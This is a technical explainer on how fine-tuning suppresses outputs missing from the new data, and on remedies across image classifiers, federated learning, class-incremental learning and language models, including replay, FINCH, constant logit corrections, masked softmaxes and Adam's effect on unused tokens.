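Replay mixes some of the original training data into the fine-tuning data. When a replayed frame contains a "zh", the gradient on the "zh" logit is p_k − 1, so training raises that logit on the kind of input where "zh" is correct. A KL penalty can also push an output up, but only back towards a fraction of the probability the old model gave it.

If a share f of the training examples is replayed from the old data, and an output has rate r in that data, the balance condition gives the output an average probability of f·r. With 10% replay, the biases alone would therefore give the output a tenth of its old rate, as they would under KL regularisation with ρ = 0.1. But if the network's features distinguish old inputs from new ones, it can keep the old rates for the old inputs. This may be why a modest number of old recordings was enough to restore Spanish and Polish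 in the recogniser adapted to Ukrainian.

Replay can also miss rare outputs. An output that is correct once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent replayed examples. Engineers who have the old data can avoid this by choosing examples so that each output appears at least a few times. They rarely have that data for most modern language models, because developers keep some or all of the pretraining data private, as Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*.

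Pseudo-rehearsal replaces the old data with artificial examples. The engineer generates inputs, records the pretrained network's outputs for them, and trains on these pairs along with the new data. Hawkins and colleagues did this on a small scale. Before each game, they had their network generate a caption for every image and added these captions to the pool of examples it kept training on.

Artificial examples can restore an output to its old probability, but only real examples can raise it further. If the target is the old probability, the gradient p_k − o_k is zero at the start and pushes the output up only after it has fallen. The same is true on average if the target is a single answer drawn from the old probabilities. If the old network mistakes a "zh" for "sh", pseudo-rehearsal reinforces the mistake, whereas replay trains on the correct label.

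### Adjusting the learning rate

Prashant and colleagues reduce forgetting without old data and without changing the targets. Their method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the training loss is high. The reasoning starts from the gradient on the logits, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target. The length of this difference is at most √(2L), where L is the loss. If the network's internal derivatives are bounded, one step with learning rate η can therefore raise the loss on old data by at most about a constant times η√L. FINCH keeps this product steady by setting

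η = η_base / √L

where L is a running average of the loss, with an upper limit on η. A loss of 4 nats halves the base rate and a loss of 0.25 nats doubles it, unless the limit applies.

In one experiment they fine-tuned two language models on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change, in percentage points, on four general benchmarks:

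| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Ignoring high-loss tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

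Ignoring the tokens hardest for the model to predict prevented nearly all learning, because the invented names and facts are those tokens. A small fixed learning rate lost more than 40% of the gain in accuracy. The L2 penalty barely reduced learning but removed less than half of the forgetting. FINCH removed almost all the forgetting with no clear drawback. The KL penalty in *A Deafening Silence* removed nearly all the forgetting but also nearly all the learning. However, the two studies used different tasks and settings, and Prashant and colleagues did not include a KL penalty in their comparison.

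The FINCH paper reports a 93% reduction in forgetting across two models and three tasks. This figure adds up signed changes, so gains on one benchmark offset losses on another. For Llama-3-8B, a fall of 4.2 points on one test of common sense is partly offset by a rise of 2.2 on another. Some damage also remained outside these benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, the error in the model's stated confidence rose by 9.1 points with FINCH, compared with 14.7 with plain fine-tuning.

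It is less clear whether FINCH protects unobserved tokens, because its targets for them are still zero. In the bias-only model, the decline of these tokens depends on the sum of the step sizes, so moving the large steps from the start of training to the end would make no difference. FINCH's benefit more likely comes from smaller changes to the hidden layers early on, when the errors are largest. Prashant and colleagues measured accuracy on whole tasks, but testing this explanation would require measuring the loss on old text, grouped by how often each token occurred in the new data.

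## Image classifiers: lost knowledge or unbalanced scores

KL penalties, replay and smaller steps act during training. If fine-tuning only lowers the scores of outputs missing from its training data, an engineer could instead correct those scores afterwards. The best evidence on whether this works comes from image classifiers, which have few enough outputs for researchers to test each one on images of its class.

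### A new style, but only some of the classes

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, fine-tune a classifier that already recognises many classes in one visual style. The new images are in a different style and show only some of those classes, and the original training data is no longer available. The fine-tuned classifier must still recognise every class in the new style.

One of their tests used Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and photographs). They trained a network on one style, fine-tuned it on 30 of the classes in another, and tested it on all 65 in that second style. Averaged over six pairs of styles, accuracy on the 35 classes left out of fine-tuning fell from about 66% to 22%. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy across all 65 classes from 63.9% to 53.5%, even though the test pictures were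 in the new style.

Such a loss can be dangerous. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, on 30 photographs of six non-toxic fungi that each have a toxic look-alike. The number of toxic specimens that CLIP labelled as non-toxic species rose from 14 of 30 before fine-tuning to 29 of 30 afterwards.

The missing classes seem to matter more than the shortage of images. In the move from art to clip art, fine-tuning on all the available images reduced accuracy on the missing classes from 50.3% to 9.1%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the images per class, for the same number of steps, reduced it only to 19.7%. Tu and colleagues suggest that fitting more data requires larger changes to the weights.

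They interpreted the drop as catastrophic forgetting and looked for a way to learn the new style without disturbing the classes. Their remedy has four parts:

- At each round, ten copies of the model train briefly on the new data, each without three randomly chosen classes, and the program averages their changes. Each copy becomes biased towards different classes, but all of them learn the same style, so averaging should cancel much of the bias and keep the style.
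- The output layer stays frozen.
- A KL penalty keeps the probabilities within the unobserved group close to their old values.
- Another penalty stops the features from collapsing into a few directions, which Tu and colleagues had observed during ordinary fine-tuning.

The KL penalty covers only the unobserved classes, so lowering all their logits by the same amount doesn't change it. It protects the order of these classes but doesn't stop their scores from falling together. With all four parts of the remedy, accuracy on the unobserved Office-Home classes was 66.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning, and overall accuracy rose to 72.0%. The remedy worked less well on the fungi, where the model still labelled 25 of the 30 toxic specimens as non-toxic.

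### What fine-tuning had damaged

Mai and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Holistic Transfer*, took the fine-tuned classifier apart to find out what had failed. They used three sets of tests:

- Office-Home, with the same 30 observed and 35 unobserved classes per test.
- Eight datasets from VTAB, a benchmark that ranges from pets to satellite images. They started from CLIP and fine-tuned it on a random half of each dataset's classes.
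- Two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One has paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and the other has sketches of all 1,000. They started from a network trained on the photographs and again used a random half of the classes.

In every case they trained all the weights with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches.

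The study used a nearest-class-mean classifier to test the features separately from the output layer. This classifier averages the feature vectors of labelled images from each class, then assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. The method needs labelled images of the unobserved classes, so it can diagnose a fault but can't repair a classifier when those images don't exist.

The table gives accuracy on test images of unobserved classes, before and after fine-tuning. The VTAB figures are averages over its individual datasets, and the Office-Home figures are averages over pairs of styles.

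| Test | ImageNet sketches | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, choosing among all classes | 23.4% → 5.3% | 57.4% → 39.1% | 65.5% → 22.4% |
| Network, choosing among unobserved classes only | 29.6% → 55.2% | 64.6% → 68.9% | 71.5% → 73.7% |
| Nearest class mean, choosing among all classes | 32.4% → 49.4% | 77.2% → 80.5% | 73.7% → 75.8% |

The features improved, and so did the network's ability to tell the unobserved classes apart. On the sketches, the right class scored highest within the unobserved group on 55% of the images but highest overall on only 5%. On the other 50%, an observed class had a higher logit. Mai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had damaged only the choice between the two groups. (For the ImageNet renditions, they report an accuracy of 37.9% within the unobserved group, but this is inconsistent with the area of 0.46 under their seen-unseen curve,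 which can't exceed that accuracy.)

Some datasets differ from the averages. On flowers, nearest-class-mean accuracy on the unobserved classes fell from 92.1% to 88.5%. On textures, the network's accuracy within the unobserved group fell from 53.9% to 50.7%. These losses are small compared with the drops in accuracy among all classes, which were 19 points for flowers and 31 for textures.

A shift in scores can by itself reduce accuracy on a class to zero. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted 15 from the bias of one class in a trained ten-class classifier. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to zero, while accuracy on the others rose from 95.5% to 96.1%. No other weight changed, so adding 15 back to the bias would fully restore accuracy on the class.

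Zheng and colleagues meant this as a warning to researchers who try to delete classes from a network, often for privacy reasons, and take zero accuracy as a sign of success. They also fine-tuned the classifier in the ordinary way on seven of its ten classes. The biases of the three missing classes ended up well below the others, as expected from the gradient.

### Repair with one constant

If the classifier goes wrong only in choosing between the observed and unobserved classes, adding one constant γ to all the unobserved logits should recover much of the lost accuracy. Testers vary γ to draw the seen-unseen curve, but an engineer has to choose a single value without any images of the unobserved classes. Mai and colleagues propose two ways to choose it.

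The average logit gap method calculates γ from the fine-tuning images themselves. For each image, it subtracts the average logit of the unobserved classes from the average logit of the wrong observed classes, meaning those other than the image's correct class. γ is the mean of this difference over all the images. For example, if the wrong observed classes average 2 and the unobserved ones average −1, γ is 3. The method relies on the two averages having been about equal in the pretrained network, which Mai and colleagues confirmed for Office-Home.

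Pseudo cross-validation estimates γ by simulating the problem with the observed classes. The engineer splits these classes into two groups, fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained network on one group, and finds the γ that balances accuracy between the two. Mai and colleagues did this three times with different splits and applied the resulting γ to the network fine-tuned on all the observed classes.

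The results below are accuracies in percent, with the two ImageNet variants averaged:

| Method | ImageNet: all | ImageNet: unobserved | VTAB: all | VTAB: unobserved | Office-Home: all | Office-Home: unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.6 | 23.8 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.3 | 3.5 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 | 22.4 |
| Remedy of Tu and colleagues | 47.5 | 23.1 | 63.8 | 43.5 | 72.0 | 66.6 |
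| Plain, γ from average logit gap | 55.9 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 44.9 |
| Plain, γ from pseudo cross-validation | 57.1 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
| Plain, γ tuned on the test data | 60.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning on images of all classes | 71.1 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

The best overall accuracies with a constant γ, and the accompanying accuracies of 47.6%, 62.8% and 66.9% on unobserved classes, come from choosing γ on the test data. Mai and colleagues call this cheating and include the results only as an upper limit. They still show how much accuracy a single constant can recover. On Office-Home, accuracy is slightly higher than before fine-tuning on the unobserved classes and nine points higher overall.

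Neither practical method is reliable everywhere. The average logit gap did better than plain fine-tuning on all three benchmarks, but it gave too small a constant and recovered only about half of the loss on Office-Home. This may be because it compares averages, whereas the network's answer depends on the highest logit in each group.

Pseudo cross-validation came close to the upper limit on Office-Home but gave too large a constant on VTAB. This reduced VTAB accuracy on the observed classes from 86.4% to 47.1% and left overall accuracy below that of the original network. One VTAB dataset has only five observed classes, so trial fine-tuning on some of them may be a poor guide to fine-tuning on all of them.

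The area under the seen-unseen curve compares the networks without depending on the choice of γ. Plain fine-tuning had a larger area than Tu and colleagues' specialised training on the ImageNet variants (0.439 against 0.317), VTAB (0.586 against 0.553) and Office-Home (0.632 against 0.618). The specialised training was more accurate on unobserved classes than uncorrected plain fine-tuning, but a correction could recover more accuracy after plain fine-tuning.

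Fine-tuning on images of all the classes gave an overall accuracy 9 to 11 points higher than adding the best constant did. Some of that difference comes from confusion among the unobserved classes, which adding the same constant to all their scores can't change.

### Why the order of the unobserved classes survives

The update to the output layer explains why one constant can be enough. As with the speech sounds, each training step subtracts a multiple of every training image's feature vector from the weight vector, or row, of an unobserved class. The multiple is proportional to the probability that the network gives the class on that image. So if two unobserved classes have similar probabilities on the training images, their rows move in nearly the same way.

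Suppose every unobserved row changes by the same vector d. On an image with features h, each unobserved logit then changes by d · h, so the differences between these logits stay the same. For example, a network might give a picture of a mug the logits 6 for "mug", 4 for "bottle" and 5 for "bucket", and only "bucket" might appear in the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning lowers both unobserved logits by 3.5 and raises "bucket" to 7, "mug" still leads "bottle" by 2, and any γ above 4.5 restores the right answer.

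The drop can vary from image to image because d · h depends on h, so a single constant works well only if the drop is similar on most images. Changes in the hidden layers could also alter the order, even if the rows moved together.

In the networks fine-tuned on sketches and on Office-Home, Mai and colleagues found that the rows of unobserved classes had moved in very similar directions. The rows of observed classes had moved in different directions, because training has to separate those classes from each other. On sketches of unobserved classes, the logit of the right class and the highest logit among the other unobserved classes both fell during training, but the difference between them stayed about the same.

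This seems to conflict with the speech example, in which one step lowered "zh" far more than "oy" because "zh" resembled the training data. The difference may come from how Mai and colleagues divided the classes. With a random split, most unobserved classes probably have some similar classes among the observed ones, so none falls much further than the rest. A less even split could disturb the order. Similar repairs made after training have also failed in language models.

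The angles between the classifier's rows and the features must account for most of the imbalance. The rows of observed classes also grow much longer during fine-tuning, and longer rows can produce larger logits. But when they used a classifier that gives all rows the same length, accuracy on unobserved classes rose only from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home and from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants.

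The improvement in the features has a similar explanation. In a network with one linear hidden layer, U, a training step changes the features of a new image x by

Δh(x) = −(η/N) · Σ_i g_i (x_i · x)

where x_i are the N training images in the batch and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of x_i. The new image's features thus move mostly in the same direction as those of the training images it resembles. If a change from photographs to sketches affects dogs and wolves alike, learning to recognise sketched dogs also corrects the features of sketched wolves. Similarity to the training data can therefore harm an unobserved class in the output layer and help it in the hidden layers.

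This derivation is for a very simple network and assumes that similar classes need similar corrections. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) gives some support from larger networks. Features transferred best to unseen classes when the training data came from the same domain as those classes. Adding related classes to the training data generally improved transfer, while adding unrelated ones made little difference.

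### Freezing the output layer

If fine-tuning harms the unobserved classes by changing their rows in the output layer, freezing that layer should help protect them. Tu and colleagues found that freezing it raised accuracy on unobserved Office-Home classes from 22.4% to 43.4%, and they considered this step essential. On VTAB, it made almost no difference (34.9% against 34.8%).

Mai and colleagues found that it also made the features worse:

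| What fine-tuning changed | ImageNet variants: area | ImageNet variants: nearest class mean | Office-Home: area | Office-Home: nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 32.5% | 0.499 | 73.7% |
| All weights | 0.439 | 50.5% | 0.632 | 75.8% |
| Everything except the output layer | 0.356 | 36.3% | 0.603 | 69.5% |
| Only the output layer | 0.218 | 32.5% | 0.595 | 73.7% |

The nearest-class-mean columns give accuracy on images of unobserved classes. On Office-Home, fine-tuning with the output layer frozen made the features worse for recognising those classes.

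Mai and colleagues suggest that the training loss pushes down the logits of unobserved classes through whichever weights are trainable. If the output layer is trainable, much of the change happens in its rows. If it's frozen, those logits can only fall if the features move away from the rows for the unobserved classes, which may remove information that the classes depend on. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it would also fit the Whisper experiment in which adapting only the encoder, with the whole decoder frozen, harmed English more than adapting only the decoder.

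The two studies reach opposite recommendations because they measure different things. Freezing the output layer keeps the scores closer to balance, which improves the network's uncorrected answers, but it lowers the accuracy the network could reach with the right constant. An engineer who can't choose that constant reliably may still prefer the frozen layer.

Freezing the features and training only the output layer means that fine-tuning can neither damage nor improve the features. This produced a smaller area than training all the weights, especially on the ImageNet variants, where the original network had the most difficulty with the change of style.

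### Where the repair falls short

Fine-tuning on a random half of the classes is a favourable case, because a real user may have only a few classes, or classes that all resemble each other. Mai and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned on sketches of dogs only (118 classes), mammals only (218) or animals only (398), and tested on all 1,000 classes. The area under the curve still rose, but by less than with random splits, since a network learns little about sketched trucks from sketches of dogs. On Office-Home, the gains shrank considerably when the network trained on very few, similar classes.

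The choice of optimiser also matters. SGD gave good results across learning rates from a hundredth to ten times the default. Adam and other adaptive methods did noticeable damage when the learning rate or weight decay was too high, and matched SGD only at small enough settings. This may be partly because Adam can move a weight with tiny but steady gradients as far as one with large gradients. Many engineers use adaptive optimisers by default, so their networks may not behave like those in the main experiments.

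Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, are a harder test. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on the earliest images from each new location and tested on later ones. Accuracy on unobserved species fell from 25.9% to 0.6% among all classes, and from 33.9% to 27.3% among the unobserved species alone. Nearest-class-mean accuracy was 32.0% before and 31.8% after, so the features had neither improved nor clearly deteriorated, but the output layer now confused the unobserved species with each other more often. Adding a large enough constant to the unobserved species' scores would raise their accuracy among all classes to 27.3%, but it would lower accuracy on the observed species and could not reverse the fall among the unobserved species alone. Mai and colleagues attribute the poorer result to changes in the images over time.

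*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, partly supports the repair. They started with BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images of living things. At each of 20 cameras, they repeatedly fine-tuned it on all past images and tested it on images from the next period. Accuracy averaged over species was 53.2%, compared with 75.8% without fine-tuning.

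They then changed the training in two ways. They used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and a loss called balanced softmax:

L = −log( n_y exp(z_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(z_c) )

Here n_c is the number of training images of species c. The loss uses these counts to account for how common each species is, so the logits don't have to. A species with no images has n_c = 0 and drops out of the sum, so the loss as written doesn't push its logit down. With both changes, accuracy at the 20 cameras rose to 82.2%. In a separate comparison that didn't involve predicting future periods, accuracy was 85.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.1% with balanced softmax alone, 86.0% with LoRA alone and 90.3% with both.

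On 50 other cameras, adding a constant to the logits of absent and uncommon species raised accuracy further, from 79.8% to 83.7%. But Jeon and colleagues chose the constant that worked best on the future images, so the gain is again an upper limit. They describe choosing the constant without future data as an open problem.

Rare classes pose a different problem from unobserved ones. If a species has three training images, training raises its score on those three, so its row moves towards their features and no longer follows the rows of the unobserved species. The classifier may then do well on images of the species that resemble those three and badly on others. A constant chosen for unobserved species could be too large for some rare species and too small for others. Jeon and colleagues used one constant for both groups and didn't report results for each group separately.

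Jeon and colleagues also tested species with fewer than ten images in a period, which their main results leave out. When they added these species to the test at ten cameras, a model trained with the improved method on images from all periods reached 66.8%, against 73.1% for the original BioCLIP 2. Without the rare species, the trained model had been ahead, by 88.3% to 82.5%. They think it adapted too much to the common species. They didn't try adjusting the scores with a constant in this test, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from unbalanced scores.

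Other results from CLIP are consistent with scores changing faster than the model loses ability. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracks the model during fine-tuning. After an early period of useful learning, its accuracy on unseen classes changed only gradually, while its logits moved further from those of the original model and its confidence estimates became less accurate.

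Fine-tuning can damage a model's features for images from another domain. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that after CLIP was trained on satellite images of ten types of land use, most fine-tuning methods left it less accurate on unrelated datasets such as traffic signs. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset and tested it on others, and accuracy fell most on the datasets most similar to the new data. They let the model choose only among the classes of the dataset under test, so an imbalance between those classes and the fine-tuning classes can't explain the drop.

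Mai and colleagues tested the unobserved classes only in the new style, so their experiments don't rule out such damage. A network that has learned to recognise sketches of wolves may have become worse at recognising photographs of them. Adding the same constant to the score of every class in a test doesn't change which class scores highest, so repairing this loss would take at least a new output layer, and possibly new features.

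## When classes are split between devices or arrive one after another

The same one-sided push on missing classes occurs in two other fields. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one model without sharing their data, and each may lack some of the classes. In class-incremental learning, a model learns new classes in groups and has little or no data left for the old ones. Researchers in both fields have tried to fix the problem by changing the training loss.

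### Training on many devices

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, each device trains its copy on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. Hospitals, for example, can train a model together this way without exchanging patient records.

When real data is split between sites, some sites can lack whole classes. In *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew*, Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues (2026) used skin images from six centres, divided into eight classes of lesion. One centre, with 814 images, had only three of the eight. Giving each centre its own scale and shift for every logit brought no clear improvement. But they tested each centre's model only on that centre's own images, which don't include its missing classes, so the scores can't show whether the model had lost the ability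 to predict them.

In *MAP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) describe the update to a class's row in the output layer as pulling the row towards the features of that class's images and pushing it away from the features of all other images. On a device with no images of the class, the row is only pushed away.

Li and colleagues trained a network on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The gradient on the rows for the two missing classes was large at first and nearly zero by the end. After one pass through the data, the two rows were almost identical, probably because each missing class is pushed down in proportion to its probability, so the one with the higher logit falls faster. This network had never learned the missing classes, so it had no knowledge of them to lose. In pretrained networks, the order of the classes missing from the fine-tuning data has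 mostly survived.

### What averaging does to a class that one device holds

Suppose two phones train the output layer of a photo classifier. Phone A has pictures of horses but no zebras, and phone B has both. If the hidden layers stay fixed, averaging the rows also averages the logits. On a picture of a zebra, the logits might be:

| Model | "Zebra" | "Horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 4 | 3 |
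| Phone A after training | 1 | 5 |
| Phone B after training | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3.75 |

Phone B's model recognises the zebra more clearly than before, but the averaged model classifies it as a horse. If phone A's "zebra" row had not changed, the average for "zebra" would be 4.5 and the answer would be right.

Leaving the "zebra" row alone may not be enough when the class is rarer. With nine phones like A and one like B, the average scores are then 4.1 for "zebra" and 4.75 for "horse". The model still gets the picture wrong, because nine phones have raised the score for "horse" on images that look like horses.

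The damage depends on how long the devices train between averages. If every device took a single gradient step, and the server weighted the devices by their amount of data, the average would be the same as one step on all the data together, including phone B's full upward push on "zebra". Over many local steps, phone B's push shrinks as it learns its zebras, while phone A keeps making "zebra" less likely, with no zebra examples to correct it.

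### Restricted softmax and logit calibration

Li and colleagues weaken the push with a restricted softmax, in which each device multiplies the logits of its missing classes by a factor α between 0 and 1 during training. The gradient on a missing class's row is then α times the class's probability times the features. At α = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At α = 0 the row stays fixed, apart from any weight decay, and the missing class adds a constant 1 to the softmax denominator.

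Values of α between 0 and 1 don't always weaken the push, because α also changes the probability. If a missing class has a logit of 5 and a small share of the probability, α = 0.9 cuts the push by about 45%. If its logit is −5 instead, scaling raises it to −4.5, which increases the probability and makes the push about 48% stronger.

They tested the method with 100 simulated devices, each holding a random subset of the classes. Over eight combinations of dataset and network, average accuracy on all classes was 64.0% with ordinary averaging and 66.6% with the restricted softmax. They reported the best of several settings for each method. Scaffold, which corrects the drift between devices' updates without changing the softmax, also reached 66.6%. Adding the restricted softmax to Scaffold gave 66.4%, so the two methods may be correcting much the same problem.

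When Li and colleagues combined the restricted softmax with a method for personalising each device's model, they compared five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and preferred 0.9. The comparison didn't include α = 0, so it doesn't show what stopping the push completely would do.

A restricted softmax also treats a class with one image as fully present. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, use the number of images instead. Before the softmax, each device subtracts

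τ · n_c^(−1/4)

from the logit of class c, where n_c is its number of images of that class and τ sets the strength. With τ = 1, the deduction is 0.1 for a class with 10,000 images, 0.5 for one with 16 and 1 for one with a single image. To fit the images of a rare class despite the deduction, the network has to learn a higher raw logit for it, and at test time the deduction is gone. As n_c approaches zero the deduction grows without limit, so a missing class drops out of the softmax and gets no push. The balanced softmax in the camera-trap study works on the same principle.

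Zhang and colleagues first measured the problem class by class. They took a model that five devices had trained together for 400 rounds and had each device train it further on its own data. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the classes missing from a device's data.

They then compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices. In the most uneven split, calibration raised accuracy from 37.63% to 54.55%. That split contained both rare and missing classes, so the gain could have come from either. Another split gave each device two equally large sets of images, each from one class. The deductions for the classes on a device are then equal and cancel out, so only the effect on missing classes remains. Calibration raised accuracy from 52.23% to 61.87%, while the restricted softmax reached 55.91%. This is fairly direct evidence that the push on missing classes is harmful, and that removing it completely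 can work better than weakening it.

Part of calibration's benefit may come from faster learning. In a less uneven split, calibration raised accuracy from 54.25% to 70.41% with one pass through the local data per round, but only from 80.61% to 81.99% with 20 passes. If the main obstacle were the push towards zero that builds up during local training, calibration should help more when local training is longer.

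### Classes that arrive in sequence

In class-incremental learning, the old classes are the unobserved ones. Without old data, training only pushes their scores down. Guo and colleagues found that the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones even with replay. Showing the network the same number of images from every class doesn't fully fix this. The network has already trained on the stored images many times and classifies them confidently, so it gives the new classes very little probability on those images, and training on them hardly lowers the new classes' scores, which end up too high.

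The result is a bias towards recent classes. In *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in 20 groups of five. They used each new image once, alongside images replayed from a store of 5,000. After training, the network assigned 5,852 of the 9,500 test images of older classes, or 62%, to one of the five newest classes. It assigned only 37 of the 500 test images of the newest classes to older ones. The newest classes also had higher average weights in the output layer.

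One remedy computes the loss only over the classes that occur in the current batch:

L = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_(c in batch) exp(z_c) )

One remedy is to compute the softmax only over the classes in the batch, so the logit of an absent class gets no gradient. Another is to use separate softmaxes, one over the new classes for new images and one over the old classes for replayed images, so the loss on a new image can't push down an old class's logit.

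In their 2021 survey, Mai and colleagues tested both, and also ran a test that isolates the output layer. They kept the features from ordinary training but replaced the output layer with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which they built from the stored images. The table shows accuracy over all 100 classes at the end of training:

| Method | 1,000 stored images | 5,000 stored images | 10,000 stored images |
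|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 7.6% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Loss over classes in the batch | 14.0% | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| Separate softmaxes | 12.3% | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary loss, nearest class mean | 14.6% | 27.6% | 31.0% |

With 10,000 stored images, replacing the output layer recovered 12.6 points, so the features contained much more information about the old classes than was evident from the network's answers. A network trained on all the data together for 70 passes reached 49.7%. The remaining gap must come partly from weaker features, since the sequential network trained on each new image only once, and perhaps partly from class means calculated from few images.

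Changing the loss recovered less than replacing the output layer, except with the smallest image store, where the batch-only loss recovered nearly as much. A better optimiser also seems to leave most of the bias. Khawand and Colliaux (2026), in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, repeated the replay experiment with an optimiser that adjusts each step for its effect on the network's output probabilities. With 10,000 stored images, this raised accuracy from 21.8% to 23.9%.

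Engineers can also freeze the rows of the unavailable classes, as Kwok and colleagues did for unused tokens in Whisper. Freezing protects these classes less than leaving them out of the loss or setting α to 0, because those two methods also stop training from moving the features away from the rows.

### What masking costs

Leaving classes out of the softmax, or masking them, also removes the competition that trains a network to tell classes apart. Suppose a network learns cats and dogs with one softmax and horses and zebras with another. Adding 10 to the "cat" and "dog" logits on every image changes neither loss, but when all four classes are compared, the network will label almost every zebra a cat or a dog. Subtracting a constant from those two logits would fix this error, but it wouldn't give the network features that distinguish a dog from a horse, which neither loss trains it to find.

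Guo and colleagues' loss has separate softmaxes for old and new classes, plus a term in which the two groups compete. Removing that term lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 31.4% to 29.9%. This probably understates how much masking lowers accuracy, because each group counts as old once the next one arrives, and then competes with all the earlier classes on replayed images. In their experiment, only the last ten of the 100 classes would never have competed with the rest.

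Masking's drawback is greatest when a device has only one class. A softmax over one class always gives it a probability of 1, so the masked loss is zero and the device learns nothing. *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with ten devices, each holding one class of CIFAR-10. None of the 15 existing methods it compared, including the restricted softmax and logit calibration, got above 12.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

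Their own method reached 67.3% by giving each device an extra class called "unknown". Each device also trains on a shared set of unlabelled images, with targets divided between its own best guess and "unknown", so that its real class is not the only one it learns to predict. The devices then send the server their predictions on the shared images instead of their model weights. When the server combines these predictions, it counts those that label an image "unknown" less, and it removes the extra class from the result.

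This requires suitable shared images, which in the experiment came from the same collection as the private ones. The final system also combines the predictions of all ten devices' models, which may explain some of its advantage over methods that produce a single averaged model.

An engineer without old or shared images can simulate the missing competition. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, store the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each class's features. They turn the features of an available image of class y into artificial features for an absent class c:

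h_c = μ_c + σ_c · (h(x) − μ_y) / σ_y

The output layer trains on these alongside the real features, which pushes up the absent class's output and lets it compete with the new classes. The stored means stay valid only if the part of the network that computes the features is frozen. The method therefore adds new feature networks when needed, but these have no statistics for classes missing from their training data.

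In a test that began with 50 classes and added more in ten steps, filling the unknown values with zeros gave a final accuracy of 17.1%, while copying them from the available image gave 45.2%. The zeros probably made the artificial examples too easy to recognise, so the output layer learned to spot the zeros instead of the old classes.

Masking should do less harm when a pretrained network is fine-tuned only once. Pretraining has already trained the network to distinguish all the classes, and it keeps this ability as long as its weights don't change too much. But masking doesn't stop the observed classes' scores from rising on similar images, or the features from changing. That may be why balanced softmax helped in the camera-trap study only when combined with LoRA, which limits how the weights can change.

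## Language models: output embeddings of words the new data lacks

Language models often choose among 50,000 or more tokens, so even a fairly large new dataset leaves many of them out. Under plain gradient descent, the push on a missing token's output weakens as its probability falls. Engineers usually train these models with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size for each weight separately, and this can keep the push strong even when the probability is low.

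### How Adam enlarges a small push

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, as Kingma and Ba explain in *Adam* (2014). One, m, averages recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, each step changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

By default, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v roughly the last 1,000. The constant ε is 0.00000001 and mainly prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so the weight moves by the full learning rate η however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

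A token's output embedding is its row in a language model's output layer. The gradient on the output embedding of a token missing from the fine-tuning data may be tiny, but in similar contexts it always points the same way.

Suppose a model has 1,000 features of average size 1, the context never changes, and η is 0.00001. If Adam takes full-sized steps, each of the token's 1,000 weights moves by 0.00001 in the direction that lowers the logit. The logit falls by 0.01 per step, or 10 in 1,000 steps. If the other logits stay the same, this adds 10 nats to the token's loss. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate would lower the logit of a token with probability 0.001 by only about 0.00001 per step.

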